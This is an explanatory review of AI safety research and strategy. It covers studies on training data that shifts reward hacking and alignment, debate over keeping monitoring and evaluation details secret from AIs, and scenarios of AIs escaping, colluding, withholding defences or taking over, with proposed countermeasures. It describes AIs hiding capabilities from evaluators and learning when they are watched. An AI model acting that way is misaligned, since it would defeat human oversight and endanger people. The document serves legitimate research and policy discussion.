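Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the task. They had a model write one set of documents about a Claude that often reward hacks and another about a Claude that never does. The documents discussed the behaviour but contained no demonstrations of it. Before this training, their largest model reward hacked in 4.7% of its responses. Training on the first set raised this to 9.1%, and training on the second lowered it to 3.5%.

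The researchers then trained some of the models further in a more realistic way. This almost entirely removed the increase in the worst behaviours, such as tampering with the code that grades an answer, although some milder effects remained. The experiment also used far more text than a few worried researchers could write. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens, roughly the length of 400 books.

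In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) put such texts into the main training of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on data that contained very little about AI. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. They had written the artificial documents to match one group of scenarios but not the other, which was based on textbooks.

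| Training data | Misaligned choices, matching scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped far more. The advantage lasted through further training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The added documents reduced average scores on general tests by two to four percentage points.

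These results are encouraging, but they don't show that Park was wrong. The models were small, and each scenario was a single multiple-choice question. Tice and colleagues say their models weren't capable of pretending to be aligned, the behaviour Park feared. They also think it may still be important to filter out some details. For example, a thorough description of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when they are watching.

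Some people favour using both methods. *Frontier AI shops should be filtering and generating AI* (2026) argues that models draw on characters in their training data, so endless stories of conflict between humans and AI are dangerous. However, the good examples that Tice and colleagues added often showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it. A model trained on no text about such choices would not learn from those examples either.

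None of this gives researchers much reason to stop discussing the dangers. The If Anyone Builds It website gives the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to the website, after Grok 3 called itself "MechaHitler", Grok 4 read the public's comments about this and adopted the name too. The website blames the engineers rather than the commenters, because someone will always say things online that a developer would prefer a model not to read. A developer can add better examples to its training data much more easily than it can persuade everyone online to keep quiet.

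### What secrecy costs

Park's proposal would be worth adopting if it protected more value than it destroyed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI spends long enough in the dangerous band for secrecy to matter, and that in that case a plan the AI has read loses half its value. Publishing the plan then reduces its expected value by 10%, so secrecy is worthwhile only if it reduces the value of the research by less than that.

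The answer will depend on the research. A general theory of why models deceive people might lose only 5% of its value when an AI reads it. With the same 20% chance, publishing the theory would reduce its expected value by 1%, while secrecy would stop other researchers from building on it. The exact setting of an alarm might lose 90% of its value, so publishing it would reduce its expected value by 18%, and few outsiders need to know it. These figures are invented, but they suggest that researchers should publish most ideas and keep certain details private.

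porby's failure to find anyone eager to help run the hub suggests how expensive a broader policy could be. porby also expected that people in large organisations would submit only work they were willing to publish openly, in which case the hub would never have received their secrets.

Beginners would suffer most from secrecy. In the discussion under *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, someone new to the field asked how to get feedback on sensitive ideas without pursuing useless ones. porby said that one option was not to work on sensitive ideas at all, and had dropped several lines of research for that reason. Secrecy can therefore prevent research as well as keep it from spreading.

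In 2026 a similar dispute arose over the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities in its models. Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. A critic who had spent five years catching malicious advertisers said that nobody in that job would tell the advertisers how they were caught. The critic argued that future models would learn from the reports how Anthropic gathers evidence, what raises concern and how staff respond. The critic thought Anthropic might fail to notice when an AI began plotting against its makers, but did not claim that any current AI was doing so.

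The critic wanted Anthropic to share this material only with vetted organisations under confidentiality agreements, and admitted that this would conflict with public accountability. Anthropic's policy already lets the company remove sensitive passages from the public reports and show outside reviewers a nearly complete version, but the critic thought the public version still revealed too much.

One of the published thresholds concerns AI that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. A model trying to avoid scrutiny would learn from this to hide its ability to do AI research, but not which tasks Anthropic uses to measure that ability. Outsiders need the threshold to tell whether the company is keeping its promise, so it makes sense to publish it and keep the current tasks private.

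Keeping those tasks off the web would not be enough if the company's own models could find them in its internal files. A company that lets AI agents do its staff's work would also have to keep those agents out of the folders that describe how it tests them.

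## Defence outside the laboratory and after an escape

Keeping test plans away from an AI does not protect the rest of the world if the AI escapes anyway, or if somebody else builds one without precautions. People would then depend on hardened power grids, weapons and laboratories. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, calls it dangerous to believe that such defences are hopeless against a superintelligence that can foresee them all, because he thinks the belief is wrong and because it could lead people to do nothing at a critical moment.

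### An intelligence and its tools

Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, separates a central system, which decides what to do, from the peripheral systems through which it affects the world. Peripheral systems include weapons, factories and words, which can get other people to act. A superintelligence with no peripheral systems would be harmless, whereas an asteroid can cause a catastrophe without any intelligence. Stalin was not superintelligent, but the Soviet security apparatus let him kill a million people in 1937 and 1938. He could not have done this from Switzerland, where he would have had no such apparatus. Sotos wants any new superintelligence to be closer to that position, with few peripheral systems it could use to cause a catastrophe.

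Much of this work would be necessary even if nobody built a superintelligence. Malicious people already exist, and they can use what Sotos calls savants, programs that are far better than humans at only one or a few tasks. A superintelligence must excel at nearly everything, so he expects savants that are extremely good at biology to come first. The general-purpose models of 2026 don't fit this account neatly, but they don't weaken his point, because malicious people can use them too.

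He also points out that a superintelligence need not be all-seeing. Snakes have tiny brains, yet they bite 5 million people a year and kill 100,000 of them. This argument is weaker than it looks, because snakes have never stopped humans from taking over their habitat, even though they can kill individual people. Defenders fear that an AI would defeat humans in the same way.

His best argument is that even if a machine became superintelligent within minutes and immediately thought of a perfect plan, the plan might require things that don't exist yet, such as radio transmitters every thousand feet around the world. Making them would take time however clever the machine was, and people could thwart the plan in the meantime. They would have longer to do so if fewer dangerous tools were already available to the AI.

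The window is useful only if people notice the danger while they can still act. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to a different RAND report, argues that an AI already in control would not need to hurry, because it would have billions of years to carry out its plans. Physical delays can therefore help people who are resisting an AI, but not people who have already handed it power because they trust it.

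### How much one more actor matters

Sotos also tries to show how little a superintelligence would add to the dangers that already exist. Let N be the number of actors who could end civilisation, and p the chance that each of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, civilisation survives for y years with probability

(1 − p)^(Ny).

The median lifetime is the value of y that makes this probability one half. When p is small, it is approximately

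0.693 / (Np).

With 3,000 molecular biologists who each have a one-in-a-million chance per year, Np is 0.003 and the median lifetime is 231 years. A superintelligence as dangerous as one of these biologists would raise N to 3,001 and shorten the median by 28 days.

There is no good reason to think a superintelligence would be only that dangerous, and Sotos also tries harsher assumptions. Researchers in a 2008 survey gave a 5% chance that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100. Sotos instead supposes a 5% chance every year that it ends civilisation. He notes that this adds as much risk as giving 50,000 more people the ability to end civilisation, and he thinks that many people will have this ability before there is software with the goal of killing everyone. But if only his original 3,000 people have it, the median time until civilisation ends falls from 231 years to about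 13 when he adds the superintelligence, which then accounts for about 94% of the risk.

| Who could end civilisation | Median lifetime |
|---|---|
| 3,000 people | 231 years |
| 3,000 people and a superintelligence 100 times as dangerous as each | 224 years |
| 3,000 people and a superintelligence with a 5% yearly chance | 13 years |
| 180,000 people | just under 4 years |
| 180,000 people and a superintelligence with a 5% yearly chance | 3 years |

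With 180,000 people, the superintelligence looks unimportant only because humans would probably end civilisation within four years even without it. Sotos got that number by counting people who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, the chance of it lasting from the end of 2015 to the end of 2026 was only about 14%. Civilisation's survival is some evidence that humans pose less risk than this, in which case a superintelligence would add more to the total risk.

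The model is more useful for judging hardening. Without a superintelligence, halving each person's chance of ending civilisation doubles the median survival time from 231 years to 462. Once there is a superintelligence with a 5% yearly chance of ending it, the same improvement adds only about four months. If hardening also halved the superintelligence's chance, the median would double to about 26 years. The danger from humans is therefore a good reason to harden now, but after a hostile superintelligence appears, nearly all the benefit depends on whether hardening works against it.

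Sotos's assumption that the actors are independent is also doubtful. An AI that never attacks anyone might still teach ten times as many people how to end civilisation, which would cut the median from 231 years to 23. It might also help the police catch such people. Copies of one model are not independent of each other, because if one has dangerous goals, the others probably do too.

The risks in different years may not be independent either. For example, there might be a 10% chance that the superintelligence is hostile, and a hostile one might have a 50% chance of ending civilisation each year. The risk from it in the first year is still 5%, but civilisation's median lifetime is now about 196 years, because the superintelligence is probably harmless. This should not reassure defenders much, since there is still nearly a 10% chance that it ends civilisation within a few years.

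### Whether the defenders would have AI too

Sotos imagines a new superintelligence in a world that has otherwise changed little. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published a scenario called *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, misaligned AIs from the leading American and Chinese projects combine, take control and kill everyone with a biological weapon. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objected that in the scenario the leading AI becomes enormously more powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve.

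Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, pointed out that the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI could cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest could surely install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings. He thought a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, but that people would have some chance of surviving the first attack and fighting back.

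He preferred to protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") rather than hunt down every attacker. Central surveillance might catch attackers, but a powerful AI could take it over and use it against people. Kokotajlo agreed in principle but noted that societies catch murderers because they can't put everyone in body armour.

The strongest objection is that the defenders may have no AI they can trust. Kokotajlo (2025) explains in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that nobody in that ending ever learns how to make an AI loyal. The second-strongest AI is also misaligned, and rival companies may have merged or gone out of business. Abram Demski added in the same discussion that people would be relying on the hostile AIs to invent their defences. The AIs could fail to produce an air filter that would ruin their plan, or produce one that works badly.

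Tom Davidson, another participant, thought people might catch AIs withholding good defences. A company could ask its AI and a group of human experts separately for the 50 most promising defences, and treat it as a warning if the AI missed one of the experts' best ideas. Kokotajlo doubted that employees would agree on what such an omission meant, because a company that trusted its AI could always find an innocent explanation. Davidson admitted that a company was unlikely to go to so much trouble.

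Lukas Finnveden warned that competing AIs could collude, so even having several might not help. Davidson replied that people could offer one of them a better deal, backed by courts and contracts, in return for exposing the rest. Finnveden favoured trying this, but thought people would probably not offer enough, even if doing so would save them. Another reader doubted that people could enforce the deal afterwards.

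Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how much a head start matters. Kokotajlo feared that trustworthy AIs six months behind the leader would lose, while Davidson thought six months was unimportant when equipment takes years to build and install. Either could be right, depending on how much AI speeds up physical work. Suppose a hostile AI needs 36 months to prepare an attack, and defenders need 24 months to protect themselves but start six months later. The defenders finish in month 30, six months before the attack is ready. If AI makes physical work four times as fast for both sides and the defenders still start six months later, the attack is ready in month 9, but the defences aren't ready until month 12.

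Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of each other and at least one had an aligned AI. By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had models with similar hacking skills, so the first condition looks easier to meet than the second. Yudkowsky, who had not read Buterin's post, doubted more generally that defences keep up. He noted that chatbots had drawn some users into delusions before anyone had built an AI to talk them out of those delusions.

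This is a serious problem for Buterin's reply, but much less so for defences that people install early. A hostile AI cannot sabotage the design of a filter that was installed before the AI existed, although it may find a way around the filter. Kokotajlo agreed that defenders could do more if AI took longer to arrive. Lawfare reports that he has since developed a policy for delaying superintelligence, called *AI 2040: Plan A*.

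### When an AI is already loose

The first AI to escape for good may not be a superintelligence. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* explains why a misaligned AI of roughly human ability might flee. The AI would have to solve the alignment problem in secret to create a more powerful successor that shares its goals, and if it can't, running away may seem safer. People would then face an opponent that escaped partly because it could not make itself much stronger.

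Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers a much worse case, in which an AI has spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe. He examines three drastic measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre.

The most destructive option against an escaped AI would be to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Covering the mainland United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and large computing facilities may offer similar protection. The attack might therefore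 harm the people fighting the AI more than the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake it for a first strike and retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Shutting down the internet might stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies, but nobody controls the whole network. The United States has some influence over the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are headquartered there. However, many other computers keep copies of the directory, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would be even harder, because there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it from every infected machine without using the internet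 to coordinate.

Vermeer's remaining option is to release other AI programs. Some would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, while others would find and delete it. He thinks these programs are more likely to work than his other options, though highly speculative. Defenders could give a program of the second kind whole data centres, whereas the rogue AI might have to steal its computing power one machine at a time. But a program independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself escape human control, and restrictions that kept it under control might cause it to fail.

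He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing such a crisis is all the more important. His pessimism is convincing for an AI that has already spread widely, but it has little bearing on one that has only just reached its first few machines, because cutting their power may be enough to stop it.

These cases can be only days apart. An AI that starts on one machine and doubles the number it occupies every day has eight machines after three days, about 1,000 after ten and about a million after twenty. A response that works on the third day may be hopeless on the twentieth, even if the AI is no more intelligent. In AISI's July 2026 incident, the first alarm came after three days.

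### Preparing before the crisis

RAND has also explored how officials might respond, running four exercises in 2025 in which current and former officials and analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and have spread worldwide (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

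Many players thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. They had also struggled earlier, when they did not know who was attacking. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for war, but if it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so they wanted a quick way to identify the attacker and a private channel to the Chinese government.

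Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and planning how to disable dangerous robots. The players also asked for backup systems, communications that an AI had not compromised, and a detailed response plan. These exercises are useful mainly as evidence of what officials would lack, since the players included people who had held the jobs they were playing. They can't show what a real AI would do, because RAND wrote the scenario and decided how far the agents had spread.

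*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a separate RAND study, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers set rules for raising the alarm and practise using them, that governments consider making incident reporting compulsory, and that employees who report dangers be protected. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts is a step in this direction, but it is a company rule and doesn't set a threshold for government action.

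Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, puts more emphasis on never reaching that point. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe a "state of vulnerability" in which an AI has, or could get, enough ability and access to cause a disaster as soon as something goes wrong. The cause could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger completely. They expect commercial and military competition to push society into this state, and think a loss of control would almost certainly follow eventually.

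Whether the disaster is inevitable depends on how quickly people can reduce the risk. A constant yearly risk does eventually add up to near certainty, as it does when an attacker can keep retrying. But if the risk started at 10% and halved every year, there would be about an 81% chance that the disaster never happened. This is a reason to work on reducing the risk.

Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI only the access and permissions its task requires, especially in settings such as power grids and the military. Apollo Research adds in its summary that companies should sometimes be willing not to deploy a system. If society becomes vulnerable anyway, Stix and colleagues advise holding off disaster with tests, monitoring, limits on what the AI can do and emergency plans that people can carry out easily. These plans matter most for what they call "bounded" loss of control, which does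 great damage that people can still contain. The plans could not help after "strict" loss of control, which means human extinction.

The weakness of the last-resort tools is a better reason to start early than to give up. A plan that takes two years to prepare is almost useless if people begin it on the day of the escape. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a hostile AI escapes in the next few years, and a 50% chance that any such AI is weak enough for people to stop. If preparation raises the chance of stopping a weak one from 40% to 70%, it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points, even though it does nothing against a strong one. If only 5% of escaped AIs were weak enough, the gain would still be 0.15 points, more than the 0.1 points from the $1 billion programme in the earlier example.

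Preparation should probably begin with measures that are useful in other emergencies, such as backups, secure communications and manual controls. These would also help after an ordinary cyberattack, so governments can justify them without first agreeing on how capable AI will become. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* considers the enormous task of protecting every system an AI might attack, and these measures would be cheaper to start on. Nuclear pulses and hunter AIs have no such everyday use and could cause disasters of their own, so the case for building them in advance is much weaker than the case for studying whether they would work.
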